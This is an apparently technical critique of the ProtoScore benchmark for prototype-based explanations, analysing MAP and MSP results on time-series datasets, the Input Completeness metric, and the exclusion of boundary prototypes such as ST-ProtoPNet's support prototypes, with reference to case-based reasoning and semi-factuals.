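Resemblance = exp(−(1/M) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − z_i‖)

This score is close to 1 for the prototypes at 0 and 1, and about 0.04 with the stray included. It would have the same problem of scale as Confidence, and closeness in latent space still wouldn't guarantee a realistic picture. But it would test whether a model satisfies the resemblance assumption, which Monke and colleagues assume before scoring.

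## What the benchmark found and how far its scores can be trusted

Monke and colleagues used ProtoScore to compare the time-series methods MAP and MSP. MAP generally got the higher total score, but on several datasets its lead comes almost entirely from Input Completeness, a metric that suits the way MAP selects prototypes.

### The two methods

Obermair and colleagues train the autoencoder behind MAP's prototypes with an objective that has three parts. The autoencoder should reproduce its input, the classifier under explanation should give the reproduction the same answer as the original, and the k-means cluster centres c_i that become prototypes should point in different directions. The last part minimises the average inner product between different centres:

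S = Σ_{i≠j} c_i · c_j / (M(M − 1))

One trial tested explanations of a classifier that only decides whether a handwritten digit is a 3. MAP's ten prototypes showed all the digits, apart from some overlap between 4 and 9. They covered the dataset well, but the classifier's task doesn't require distinguishing a 1 from a 7.

MSP comes from Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*. They started from Li and colleagues' digit network, kept its terms R₁ and R₂, and added a penalty for prototypes that lie close together:

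PDL = 1 / (log((1/m) Σ_j min_{i>j} ‖p_i − p_j‖²) + ε)

The formula takes the logarithm of the average squared distance between neighbouring prototypes, and ε is a small constant. The penalty falls as prototypes move apart, from about 1.44 at an average of 2 to about 0.22 at an average of 100. As printed, though, the formula works only for averages above 1. At 0.5, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a reward of about 1.44.

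When Monke and colleagues describe how MSP trains, they mention the classification loss, the reconstruction loss and the diversity penalty, but not R₁ or R₂. Their version may therefore have lacked R₂, the term that should make the prototypes cover the dataset.

### Datasets and training

| Dataset | Contents | Instances | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | Single heartbeats | 200 | 2 |
| FordA | Engine noise | 4,921 | 2 |
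| FordB | Engine noise, with noisier test data | 4,446 | 2 |
| Wafer | Measurements from semiconductor production, about 12% abnormal | 7,164 | 2 |
| SAWSINE | Artificial sensor signals built from four basic shapes | 8,000 | 2 |
| StarLightCurve | Brightness of stars over time | 9,236 | 3 |

Monke and colleagues trained four or five models with each method on each dataset, 54 in all. Every model had two prototypes per class, for a total of four on most datasets. Training ranged from 1 to 250 epochs (passes through the training data).

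Obermair and colleagues trained both methods for 1,500 epochs so that every part of the objective would settle. Even then, MSP sometimes failed to converge. Its accuracy on ECG200 averaged 79.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points, while the separate classifier that MAP explains reached 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8. ProtoScore's comparison therefore includes many models at an early stage of training. This probably puts MSP at a greater disadvantage, because its classifier and prototypes must be learned together.

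### One metric makes the difference

On ECG200, the five MAP models had totals between 0.65 and 0.68, and the five MSP models between 0.56 and 0.64. Averaging each metric over the five models shows where the gap comes from:

| Metric | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Continuity | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Contrastivity | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Covariate Complexity | 0.67 | 0.58 |
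| Compactness | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Input Completeness | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Cohesion of Latent Space | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Most of these differences cancel out. Without Input Completeness, which counts the clusters that have a prototype near their centroid, both methods average 0.66. The same calculation on four other datasets gives a mixed picture:

| Dataset | All nine metrics: MAP | All nine metrics: MSP | Without Input Completeness: MAP | Without Input Completeness: MSP |
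|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| FordA | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FordB | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Wafer | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| SAWSINE | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On Wafer and SAWSINE, MAP still leads by 0.06. Part of this lead comes from Correctness, which measures how often the classifier assigns an instance and its decoded prototype to the same class. On SAWSINE, Correctness averages 0.94 for MAP and 0.63 for MSP. This is evidence in MAP's favour, although the dataset suits MAP well because Obermair and colleagues built it from four shapes and MAP uses four clusters.

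A total can also hide changes within one method. As the validation loss of the MAP models on ECG200 fell from 1.45 to 0.26, Correctness rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and Consistency from 0.28 to 0.46. But Contrastivity fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and Input Completeness from 0.67 to 0.57, so the total moved only from 0.65 to 0.66. Monke and colleagues caution that a high total may hide a weakness in a critical property such as Correctness, and that each property's importance depends on the application. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) likewise recommends reporting where metrics disagree instead of reducing the results to one favourable conclusion.

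### Perfect Correctness without coverage

Three of the MSP models on ECG200 have a Correctness of 1.00 and an Input Completeness of 0.00. None of their prototypes represents a cluster, yet the classifier's prediction for a prototype always matches its prediction for the instances nearest to it. Taken at face value, these scores seem to count against the coverage assumption.

Another possible explanation is that the three models gave every input the same answer, which guarantees a Correctness of 1.00 wherever the prototypes lie. The models had trained for only 1, 1 and 10 epochs, and their classification losses were 0.64, 0.75 and 1.48. A classifier that ignored the heartbeats and always predicted the true class shares (66.5% normal, 33.5% abnormal) would have a loss of about 0.64. On Wafer, the MSP model trained for one epoch shows the same pattern, with a Correctness of 1.00, an Input Completeness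 of 0.00 and a loss close to that of always predicting the class shares.

These figures make a constant answer likely but don't prove it, because a few confident mistakes can also produce a high loss, and the benchmark's tables don't include accuracies. Monke and colleagues warn that underfitted models, which have not yet learned the patterns in the data, don't form distinct clusters and that some of their scores can improve in misleading ways. Yet they present the three perfect scores on ECG200 as a strength of MSP.

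The fifth MSP model is a better test because it had learned to separate the classes, reaching a classification loss of 0.12 after 200 epochs of training. Its Input Completeness is also 0.00, but its Correctness is 0.96. If the classifier had put all four decoded prototypes in the same class, Correctness would have been around 0.67 at most. The prototypes must therefore include both classes, and nearly every instance must be assigned to a prototype on the right side of the decision boundary. With two classes, this is possible even if no prototype is near the centre of a cluster.

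The opposite combination occurs on FordA and FordB, where MAP's Input Completeness is between 0.75 and 1.00 but its Correctness is only between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as random guessing between two classes. On FordB, Correctness is 0.54 in three models and 0.46 in the fourth. These two values add up to 1, which would happen if the classifier assigned all four decoded prototypes to the same class, choosing one class in three models and the other in the fourth. If so, a user would see prototypes that cover the clusters but would learn nothing from them about where the classifier changes its answer.

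### K-means as both method and yardstick

MAP places its prototypes at k-means centres in the latent space, and ProtoScore checks whether prototypes lie near k-means centres in the same space. The test therefore favours MAP. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, notes that if a method optimises a metric while generating explanations, that metric may no longer assess them reliably.

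The two sets of centres aren't identical, because MAP clusters all the instances together, always into four clusters here, whereas ProtoScore clusters each class separately and chooses the number of clusters by the Silhouette score. So MAP can fail the test, as its first Wafer model did with an Input Completeness of 0.00 after one epoch. But a method that copied ProtoScore's procedure exactly would get a perfect score without using the classifier, since each prototype would lie at distance zero from a centroid. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form where researchers would state how a method could score highly without better explanations, and this shortcut would belong on the form for Input Completeness.

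Research on clustering gives further reasons for caution. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, point out that every index of cluster quality is based on an idea of what a cluster is, which anyone using the index adopts. *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (2024) reports a study in which none of four internal measures, which use only the data and the clusters, allowed a fair comparison of six clustering algorithms. The Silhouette score is still a defensible choice. In one example from Simpson and colleagues, its ratings of candidate clusterings had a correlation of 0.77 with how well those clusterings matched the true groups, compared with 0.04 for the Dunn index, an older measure.

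The limit that the number of clusters sets on Input Completeness also seems to have shaped these results. With four prototypes and K clusters it is 4/K, unless one prototype represents two clusters, and MAP's five scores on ECG200 match it for small values of K:

| MAP model | Input Completeness | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4/6 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4/6 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 4/7 |
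| 5 | 0.57 | 4/7 |

Monke and colleagues confirm the fraction only for the first model, where four of the six clusters ProtoScore found had representative prototypes. The fractions for the other models are inferred, but the pattern suggests that every MAP prototype represented a cluster in all five models. The score would then have varied only because ProtoScore divided the heartbeats into different numbers of clusters (five, six or seven). Model 5, which had the lowest validation loss, would have scored below model 2 for that reason alone.

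The number of clusters also doesn't reliably reflect the structure of the data. Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four true groups in which k-means finds a better clustering with three clusters than with four. SAWSINE's four noise-free shapes are known, so an evaluator could avoid this problem by measuring how closely each method's decoded prototypes match those shapes, without using k-means.

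MAP has some support from outside ProtoScore, since participants in the user study by Obermair and colleagues did better with its prototypes than with MSP's. But MAP's designers ran that study, and with only two methods to rank, a benchmark's ranking has an even chance of matching the study's by luck. Also scoring the study's third method, which shows real instances and came second, would make a stronger check.

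That check could well fail, since automatic scores don't always match what people can use. Obermair and colleagues used their own measure of how well decoded prototypes preserve the similarities between instances. On ECG200, MSP scored 5.8 and the real instances 8.1 (lower is better), though both figures varied widely between runs. Yet participants labelled the heartbeats more accurately with the real instances than with MSP.

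### The outlier test

To see how the metrics respond to unusual data, Monke and colleagues added noise to 3% of the SAWSINE signals and scored the original models on the altered dataset. Correctness and Confidence fell by at most 0.03. Consistency, Contrastivity and Compactness stayed the same because the models and their prototypes hadn't changed. The researchers conclude that the benchmark generally responds predictably.

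Two results fit that conclusion less well. First, the Input Completeness of one MSP model fell from 0.33 to 0.11, although its encoder and prototypes had not changed. A score of 0.11 requires at least nine clusters, so a few noisy signals may have caused ProtoScore to divide the data more finely. Second, Cohesion of Latent Space rose slightly in three of the four MSP models, although it should fall when points stray from their clusters.

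Monke and colleagues also trained new models on the altered dataset. The Correctness scores of the four MSP models were 0.51, 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50 on the clean data and 0.98, 0.84, 0.57 and 0.53 on the altered data, although the paper describes MSP's Correctness as stable. The outliers are probably not the main cause of these changes, because MSP's scores vary greatly between training runs even on the clean data. Three of the models trained on that data had the same validation loss of 0.14 but scored 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50. With only four or five models per method, small differences between the methods' average scores mean little.

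Some of the printed totals also don't match the mean of the scores they summarize. In the main results, the first MAP model on SAWSINE has a total of 0.78, but the mean of its nine scores is 0.75. The 0.78 is probably a misprint, since Monke and colleagues give 0.76 as their best total. The third MSP model on FordB has a total of 0.39 instead of 0.48. For the altered SAWSINE data, ten of the eighteen totals differ from the mean of their row by about 0.02 or more. According to the printed totals, adding outliers improved all four original MSP models, one of them from 0.63 to 0.68. Recalculating the means removes this improvement, and that model stays at 0.63.

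Even with correct totals, the test would show only that the scores tolerate some noise in the data, not that better explanations get higher scores. An evaluator could test for that by keeping the model and data fixed, replacing the prototypes with worse ones, such as randomly chosen instances, and checking whether the total falls.

### What MSP's penalty was for

ProtoScore excludes methods that train prototypes to lie near the decision boundary. MSP doesn't do this, but Gee and colleagues designed it with a related aim. They observed that when classes overlap, the prototypes of Li and colleagues' network tend to become extreme cases at the outer edge of the data, which can make them bad at classifying instances in the overlap. They added the diversity penalty to fix this, and wanted the resulting prototypes to help the network focus on "areas of the latent space where class separation is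 most difficult".

The same paper later states that the penalty promotes coverage of the latent space. The two aims are compatible, because if prototypes crowd together at the edges, spreading them out may bring some into the overlap. But the formula contains only the distances between prototypes, not the classes or the boundary. It also leaves out the data, so it can't guarantee coverage. *Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification* (2021) uses a diversity penalty of this kind and a separate term for the distance from each training instance to its nearest prototype.

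Gee and colleagues tested the penalty on heart traces from preterm infants, with 1,039 normal cases, 634 with mild slowing of the heart and 438 with moderate or severe slowing. The network used more prototypes for the mild class, which lies between the other two and is the hardest to recognise. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.1%. On breathing data it rose from 81.4% to 82.3%, but the standard deviations were almost 4 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance. The extra prototypes for the mild class suggest that the network needed more examples where classes overlap, but some of them could still lie deep inside the mild class rather than near a boundary.

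MSP therefore has a similar purpose to the methods that ProtoScore excludes, but it trains differently. Monke and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that boundary prototypes don't represent the dataset. But by their own metric, Input Completeness, the prototypes of four of the five MSP models on ECG200 don't represent any cluster. They included MSP and used the metric to measure this failure, and they could have done the same with boundary methods.

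## Prototypes near the decision boundary and the case for excluding them

The excluded work that Monke and colleagues cite is about an image classifier called ST-ProtoPNet. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained half of the classifier's prototypes, which they call support prototypes, to lie close to the decision boundary because they expected this to improve accuracy. They trained the other half, which they call trivial prototypes, to lie far from the boundary, inside their class.

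### The analogy with support vectors

The idea comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training instances on either side. Those instances, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary. Suppose class A has instances at −3, −2 and −1 on a line, and class B has instances at 1, 2 and 3. The support vectors are −1 and 1, the boundary is at 0, and deleting the other four instances would not move it.

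An SVM classifies a new input by computing a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the support vectors, which lie near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet does much the same with its prototypes, but these tend to lie far from the boundary. They argue that this mismatch with SVM theory may reduce accuracy.

SVM theory explains why support vectors are enough to determine an SVM's decision boundary, but it doesn't imply that a different classifier improves when its prototypes move towards the boundary. The case for support prototypes therefore depends on experiments.

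Wang and colleagues begin with the two-moons problem, in which each class forms a crescent and the two crescents interlock. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units and replaced each prototype with the nearest training instance. With ProtoPNet's training objective, the prototypes ended up far from the boundary. With the new objective, they ended up close to it, in positions similar to the support vectors of an SVM trained on the same points. The picture confirms that the method moves prototypes as intended in two dimensions, but it is not evidence about accuracy.

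### Pushing prototypes away and pulling them back

Two terms in ProtoPNet's objective keep its prototypes away from the boundary. The clustering term pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class. The separation term pushes the patches of every image away from the prototypes of other classes. Together they favour prototypes with many patches of their own class nearby and few patches of other classes, and such prototypes usually lie well inside the class.

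ST-ProtoPNet counters this with a closeness term. It treats prototypes as vectors of length 1, so the dot product of two prototypes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

closeness = Σ_{a<b} min p · q, over prototypes p of class a and q of class b

For each pair of classes, the formula finds the two prototypes that are least alike. Training tries to raise this minimum, which draws all the prototypes of the two classes together. For the trivial prototypes, Wang and colleagues use the opposite term:

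discrimination = Σ_{a<b} max p · q, over prototypes p of class a and q of class b

Here training lowers the similarity of the two prototypes that are most alike, so the classes move apart. With the published weights, the two objectives are:

support objective = classification error − 0.8 × clustering + 0.48 × separation − closeness + 0.001 × orthonormality

trivial objective = classification error − 0.8 × clustering + 0.08 × separation + discrimination + 0.001 × orthonormality

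The orthonormality term keeps the prototypes of one class different from each other. The separation term has six times as much weight in the support objective as in the other objective. While the closeness term draws the prototypes of different species together, this heavier separation term trains the encoder more strongly to keep each species' patches away from the wrong prototypes. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the encoder learn finer distinctions. The two objectives also differ, then, in how strongly they enforce separation, not only in where they move the prototypes.

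The closeness formula uses only the distance between prototypes as a stand-in for distance to the decision boundary. This is reasonable if each input gets the class of its nearest prototype, because the boundary then lies halfway between two prototypes. But ST-ProtoPNet uses part-prototypes, each of which represents a single patch, and its boundary separates whole photographs according to the sum of many matches. A patch showing an albatross's head can resemble the head of another species even if the network classifies the full photograph with near certainty. A support prototype can therefore resemble a patch from another species without coming from a photograph near the boundary.

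The formula also gives every pair of classes equal weight. With 200 bird species there are 19,900 pairs, most of them between species that nobody would confuse.

### Two branches

Both kinds of prototype share one encoder, after which the network splits into two branches, each with its own additional layers, prototypes and final layer. Training alternates between the branches with each minibatch, then projects every prototype onto the nearest training patch. In the main bird experiment, each species had five support prototypes and five trivial ones.

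The network adds the class scores from the two branches. For one photograph of a parakeet auklet, a small seabird, the support branch contributed 22.9 to the score of the correct species and the trivial branch 20.3. The support prototypes responded mainly to the beak and belly, and the trivial ones to the neck and underside.

### A small gain in accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested the network on CUB, the collection of bird photographs that ProtoPNet also used. These are the results for cropped photographs and an encoder called VGG19, averaged over five runs:

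| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG19 classifier | 74.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 77.6% |
| Trivial prototypes only | 81.2% |
| Support prototypes only | 81.8% |
| Two trivial branches | 81.8% |
| Two support branches | 82.4% |
| ST-ProtoPNet (one branch of each) | 83.2% |

The network with only trivial prototypes already gains 3.6 of the 5.6 points over ProtoPNet, so most of the improvement does not depend on prototypes near the boundary. TesNet, an earlier model from which Wang and colleagues took the orthonormality term, reached 81.4% without support prototypes.

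Support prototypes beat trivial ones by 0.6 points here and by 0.5 to 0.9 points with the five other encoders. On photographs of cars, the difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.8 points. On uncropped bird photographs, support prototypes did better with six of the seven encoders, but with ResNet-152 they scored 80.2% against 80.8% for trivial ones. Wang and colleagues report a cleaner test in their supplementary material. Adding only the closeness term to an ordinary ProtoPNet raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.7%, while adding only the discrimination term raised it to 78.6%.

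The two-branch results are more useful for judging the exclusion. A network with one support branch and one trivial branch beat a network with two support branches by 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the encoder. Support and trivial prototypes therefore seem to capture partly different information, and the best network used both.

### Birds and the sea behind them

Wang and colleagues also report that support prototypes look at the bird more and the background less. They compared the areas that activate each class's prototypes with hand-drawn outlines of the birds in uncropped photographs:

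| Measure | ProtoPNet | Trivial only | Support only | ST-ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation inside the outline (higher is better) | 48.7% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Overlap between the active area and the outline (higher is better) | 38.0% | 37.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Average activation outside relative to inside (lower is better) | 37.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% | 28.1% |

The support prototypes beat the trivial ones on all three measures, though by less than one point on the first.

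To compare support and trivial prototypes, Wang and colleagues trained networks on five bird species, including the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross. The support prototypes showed the birds' heads, bellies and other parts. Some of the trivial prototypes for the two albatrosses showed the sea surface, which often appears behind these birds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the background is an easy pattern to learn.

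A prototype that shows the sea is a poor description of an albatross, but it may be a good description of the photographs, many of which contain sea. It also reveals that the network partly recognises albatrosses by the water behind them. The outlines therefore measure whether a network uses the evidence people think it should use. A network that relies on the sea should score badly on this measure, but an explanation that reveals this reliance is working as intended.

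A pruning experiment in the supplementary material gives a different view of where support prototypes lie. ProtoPNet's pruning procedure finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and removes the prototype if fewer than three come from its class. It removed 666 prototypes from an ordinary ProtoPNet, 701 after adding the discrimination term and 409 after adding the closeness term. Wang and colleagues take the lowest number as evidence that fewer support prototypes show background. It also means that support prototypes are more often surrounded by patches of their own class, which is surprising because they are meant to lie at the edge of that class.

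### Close before projection

The published distances help to explain this. Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between prototypes of different species, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. They also measured the distance between the image patches nearest to those prototypes:

| Encoder and prototypes | Between prototypes | Between their nearest patches |
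|---|---|---|
| VGG19, support | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| VGG19, trivial | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34, support | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34, trivial | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Before projection, the support prototypes are clearly closer to each other than the trivial ones are. Projection replaces each prototype with its nearest training patch, so the two columns should agree afterwards. Because they differ, the first column must describe the prototypes before projection, and the second approximates the distances after it. With VGG19, the projected support prototypes would be 0.93 apart on average, practically the same as the trivial ones at 0.92. With ResNet-34, some of the difference between support and trivial prototypes would remain.

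If so, the prototypes that the trained VGG19 network shows to users are, on average, hardly closer to other species than trivial prototypes are. The closeness term may improve accuracy mainly by influencing what the encoder learns during training, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and less by choosing borderline examples. However, an average over 19,900 pairs of species can hide the few close pairs that matter for telling similar birds apart. In the one case the supplementary material illustrates, the support prototype shows the head of a Laysan albatross. The closest support prototype and the closest training patch from any other species both show the head of a sooty albatross.

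### The reason for the exclusion

Monke and colleagues derive the exclusion from the resemblance and coverage assumptions, arguing that boundary methods "do not represent the dataset". This objection can only be about coverage, because ST-ProtoPNet projects its support prototypes onto patches of real photographs, so they resemble the data. A patch isn't a whole instance, but the trivial prototypes are patches too.

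However, coverage is a property of the whole set, and half of ST-ProtoPNet's set is trivial prototypes. Wang and colleagues kept them because they found that support prototypes can't capture all the easy features of a class. The claim that boundary methods don't represent the dataset might be true of a network with only support prototypes, but whether it is true of the complete network is an open empirical question, which the argument for exclusion leaves out.

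Even without the exclusion, ProtoScore couldn't evaluate ST-ProtoPNet, because the benchmark requires a decoder and ST-ProtoPNet doesn't have one. ProtoScore can't evaluate ProtoPNet for the same reason, although ProtoPNet's prototypes lie far from the boundary. The exclusion therefore affects only boundary methods with a decoder, such as a version of Li and colleagues' digit network with an added closeness term.

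The exclusion also depends on what a method optimises, not on where its prototypes end up. It therefore admits MSP, even though most of MSP's prototypes on the heartbeat data represented no cluster. A method that optimises prototypes to lie near the boundary would be excluded even if projection moved them back into the class, as may happen in ST-ProtoPNet with VGG19.

### Six points on a line

The six instances from the SVM example show how ProtoScore would score boundary prototypes if it admitted them. Class A is at −3, −2 and −1, and class B is at 1, 2 and 3. Each class may have one prototype, and the classifier gives every input the class of the nearest prototype. For simplicity, each class forms a single cluster.

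Prototypes at −2 and 2 are in the middle of their classes, while prototypes at −1 and 1 are at the edge. Both pairs put the boundary at 0, so the two classifiers give the same answer for every point on the line. Both pairs also consist of real instances, which makes the resemblance term R₁ zero. The other scores are:

| Score | Prototypes at −2 and 2 | Prototypes at −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R₂ (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.67 |
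| Confidence | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Input Completeness | 1 | 0 |
| Covariate Complexity | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Contrastivity | 4 | 2 |
| Correctness, with a perfect decoder | 1 | 1 |
| Compactness | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For R₂, the three instances of a class lie at squared distances of 1, 0 and 1 from a central prototype, and at 0, 1 and 4 from one at the edge. The members of each class are 0.67 from their centroid on average, so a prototype at the centroid meets the Input Completeness condition, while one at a distance of 1 from the centroid fails it.

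Every score that differs is better for the central pair, although the two classifiers always give the same output. Correctness, the only score here that checks the classifier's output, is the same for both. ProtoScore would therefore rank boundary prototypes lower because of how it defines its scores, before anyone had tested whether they explain the classifier less well.

The result for Input Completeness depends on treating each class as one cluster, whereas ProtoScore always uses at least two. If class B were spread evenly from 1 to 3, the two clusters would have centroids at 1.5 and 2.5. A single prototype at either 1 or 2 would then represent neither cluster and score 0. The prototype at 2 would still score higher on Confidence, by 0.61 to 0.37.

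The two classifiers can differ in confidence. In the simplest version of Li and colleagues' design, where each class's score is minus the squared distance to its prototype, the central pair would give an input at 0.5 a 98% probability of belonging to class B, and the edge pair would give it 88%. Doubling the weights of the edge pair would remove this difference.

Which pair is more useful depends on what the user wants to know. If the user sees only the examples and their classes, and knows that the answer changes once along the line, the central pair shows that the change happens between −2 and 2, while the edge pair narrows this to between −1 and 1. But a user who wants to know what class B is like, and assumes the prototype is in the middle of the class, will be right with the prototype at 2 and wrong with the one at 1. A user who also knows the nearest-prototype rule can calculate the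 boundary exactly from either pair, which removes the advantage of the edge pair, but few users could do that calculation for a network that combines the distances to dozens of prototypes.

ST-ProtoPNet uses both central and boundary prototypes. Doing the same here, with all four prototypes, gives an R₂ of 0.33 and a Confidence of 0.72. No other choice of four instances gives a lower R₂. Input Completeness stays at 1, and Compactness falls to 0.79, as it would with any two extra prototypes. The boundary prototypes improve coverage here because the central prototypes already represent the middle of each class.

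### Borderline cases as explanations

Researchers in case-based reasoning argued for borderline examples long before ST-ProtoPNet. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give the example of a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. To convince you, the friend could mention someone just like you who was over the limit. If no such person exists, it is better to mention someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little and drunk less but was still over the limit, because then you almost certainly are too. Mentioning a typical drunk driver, who had drunk far more than you, would prove nothing about your case.

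The best example in this kind of argument has the same class as the query (the case to be explained) and lies between it and the decision boundary. In 2004, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues used this principle to build a method called explanation-oriented retrieval. For each attribute and class, an expert specifies how an example's usefulness changes as its value for that attribute moves away from the query's. According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert compared this method's examples with the nearest neighbours and preferred the more borderline example in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

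Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, likewise hold that the nearest neighbour has shortcomings as an explanation, and that cases should be chosen for how useful they are as explanations. Nugent and colleagues do this by fitting a simple model to the instances around the query and choosing the neighbour closest to that model's boundary. In their survey of such methods, *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) report that users were more satisfied with these examples than with nearest neighbours and had more confidence in them.

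Researchers now call these examples semi-factuals, because they support sentences of the form "even if". A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have refused the loan even if their income had been twice as high. Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual as the instance farthest from the query that still gets the same answer. On the six-point line, the semi-factual for a query at 3 is 1, and the counterfactual, the nearest instance with a different answer, is −1. Together they show that the boundary lies between −1 and 1.

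This definition can select an instance that doesn't show where the boundary is. For a query at 1, the farthest instance of the same class is 3, which is even deeper inside the class. Poché and colleagues therefore propose that a semi-factual should also be close to the boundary and lie in the direction of the nearest instance of another class. Even then, a pair of examples can be misleading, because in a complicated space the line between them may cross the boundary several times.

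These methods choose an example for each query, whereas a support prototype is fixed during training and has to serve every query. On the six-point line, a prototype at 1 works reasonably well because it is more borderline than the instances at 2 and 3, so it can support the classification of both. A prototype at 2 can support only the one at 3. With many classes, however, a prototype near one boundary may be far from another. The head of a Laysan albatross that resembles a sooty albatross helps explain why a bird is not a sooty albatross, but it may not help explain why the bird is not a gull.

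### Convincing examples

Cummins and Bridge tested their methods with data from 127 people in Dublin pubs. They knew each person's weight, sex, last meal, hours of drinking, number of drinks and breathalyser result. Their simplest method first finds the nearest instance of the other class across the boundary from the query. It then shows the instance of the query's own class that is most similar to that one. The method needs no expert to define what makes an example useful.

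Thirty staff and students each compared six pairs of examples and chose the example in each pair that better convinced them of a prediction. Twenty-seven preferred the simplest method to the older explanation-oriented retrieval, and two preferred the older method. Sixteen participants already knew the idea behind the research, but the other 14 also favored the simplest method, by 13 to 1.

This is good evidence that people find such examples convincing, but all the methods compared looked for borderline cases, so the study didn't compare borderline examples with typical ones. Cummins and Bridge also concede that the expert's definitions in the older method may have been poor.

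A larger problem is that participants saw only correct predictions. The study asked which example was more convincing, and an example that makes people accept right answers may also make them accept wrong ones. Cummins and Bridge say they want to justify the system's answers, which is a different goal from showing how the system reached them. They also warn that an example can hide uncertainty. Suppose two of the three nearest neighbours vote for "over the limit" with a similarity of 0.4 each, and the third votes for "under the limit" with a similarity of 0.75. "Over the limit" wins by 0.80 to 0.75, but a single convincing example of someone over the limit doesn't show how close the vote was.

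Semi-factuals can also change what people believe about causes. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne in which participants read about someone who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. When told that the person would have reacted even after choosing a banana split, participants judged the choice of dessert to be less of a cause. That conclusion is right if both desserts contain the allergen, but a misleading semi-factual could make an important feature look irrelevant. Aryal and Keane call the shortage of user studies a severe limitation, and write that without carefully controlled ones nobody really knows how people respond to semi-factuals from AI systems.

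ST-ProtoPNet avoids one weakness of these methods, explaining a result with something that wasn't used to calculate it. Cummins and Bridge's system, for example, classifies a case by its nearest neighbours and then explains the result with a different case. ST-ProtoPNet uses its support prototypes in the calculation by adding their similarities to the class score.

### Choosing instances for accuracy

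Researchers who study instance selection value boundary cases for another reason. They want to shrink a training set while keeping a classifier accurate, and instances deep inside a class are often redundant for that purpose. Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2026), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, call this preference for boundary cases the "boundary-proximity principle" and describe it as the central principle shared by all prototype methods.

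That claim is too strong even for the methods in their own comparison. K-means uses the centres of clusters, and edited nearest neighbour removes instances that their neighbours misclassify, many of which lie where classes overlap. Methods in this field also usually produce too many prototypes for a person to look at. For example, the two new methods of Eckert and colleagues kept 72 and 164 of the 800 instances in one artificial dataset.

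TPS and BoundaryTPS both analyse the shape of the data, such as its connected groups and loops, at different scales. BoundaryTPS gives priority to instances near other classes, while TPS first selects instances relevant to the boundary and then keeps a sample of the more typical ones. Eckert and colleagues compared the two with seven older methods on 15 real datasets and six types of classifier. TPS gave the best classification in 11.3% of the combinations and BoundaryTPS in 9.9%. With nine methods, an equal share would be 11.1%, so favouring the boundary gave no general advantage in accuracy.

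BoundaryTPS did better on a different measure, which was how well the prototypes preserved the loops in the original data. It had the best average rank and was significantly better than five of the seven older methods. A method that favours the boundary can therefore represent a dataset well in one sense, since the outline of a class captures much of its shape. It may still do badly in ProtoScore's sense, which depends on distance to the centres of clusters. The claim that boundary prototypes don't represent the dataset is therefore incomplete without a definition of "represent".

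### Borderline cases that look typical

The best argument for excluding boundary prototypes is that users may misunderstand them. People who see a few examples of a class tend to assume the examples are typical. If all the examples of an abnormal heartbeat are nearly normal, a doctor may conclude that the network recognises only mild cases, or that severe cases are rare in the data. Using real heartbeats as prototypes doesn't prevent this mistake, because a real heartbeat can still be atypical of its class.

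Borderline instances are also more likely to be errors. Cummins and Bridge note that noisy cases, which have wrong measurements or labels, tend to lie at the edge of their class, so a method that looks for the most borderline case has a high risk of selecting one. Aryal and Keane report that even Doyle and colleagues found that an example often becomes less useful close to the boundary, because it is more likely to be an outlier and therefore less convincing. In a later study on treating bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, medical experts wanted an example's usefulness to fall even more sharply as the child's age moved away from the patient's.

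Both problems can be remedied without excluding boundary prototypes. An explanation can label its examples, as MMD-critic does when it shows criticisms separately from prototypes. ST-ProtoPNet already assigns each prototype to a branch, so a display could present some as typical and others as easily confused with a particular species.

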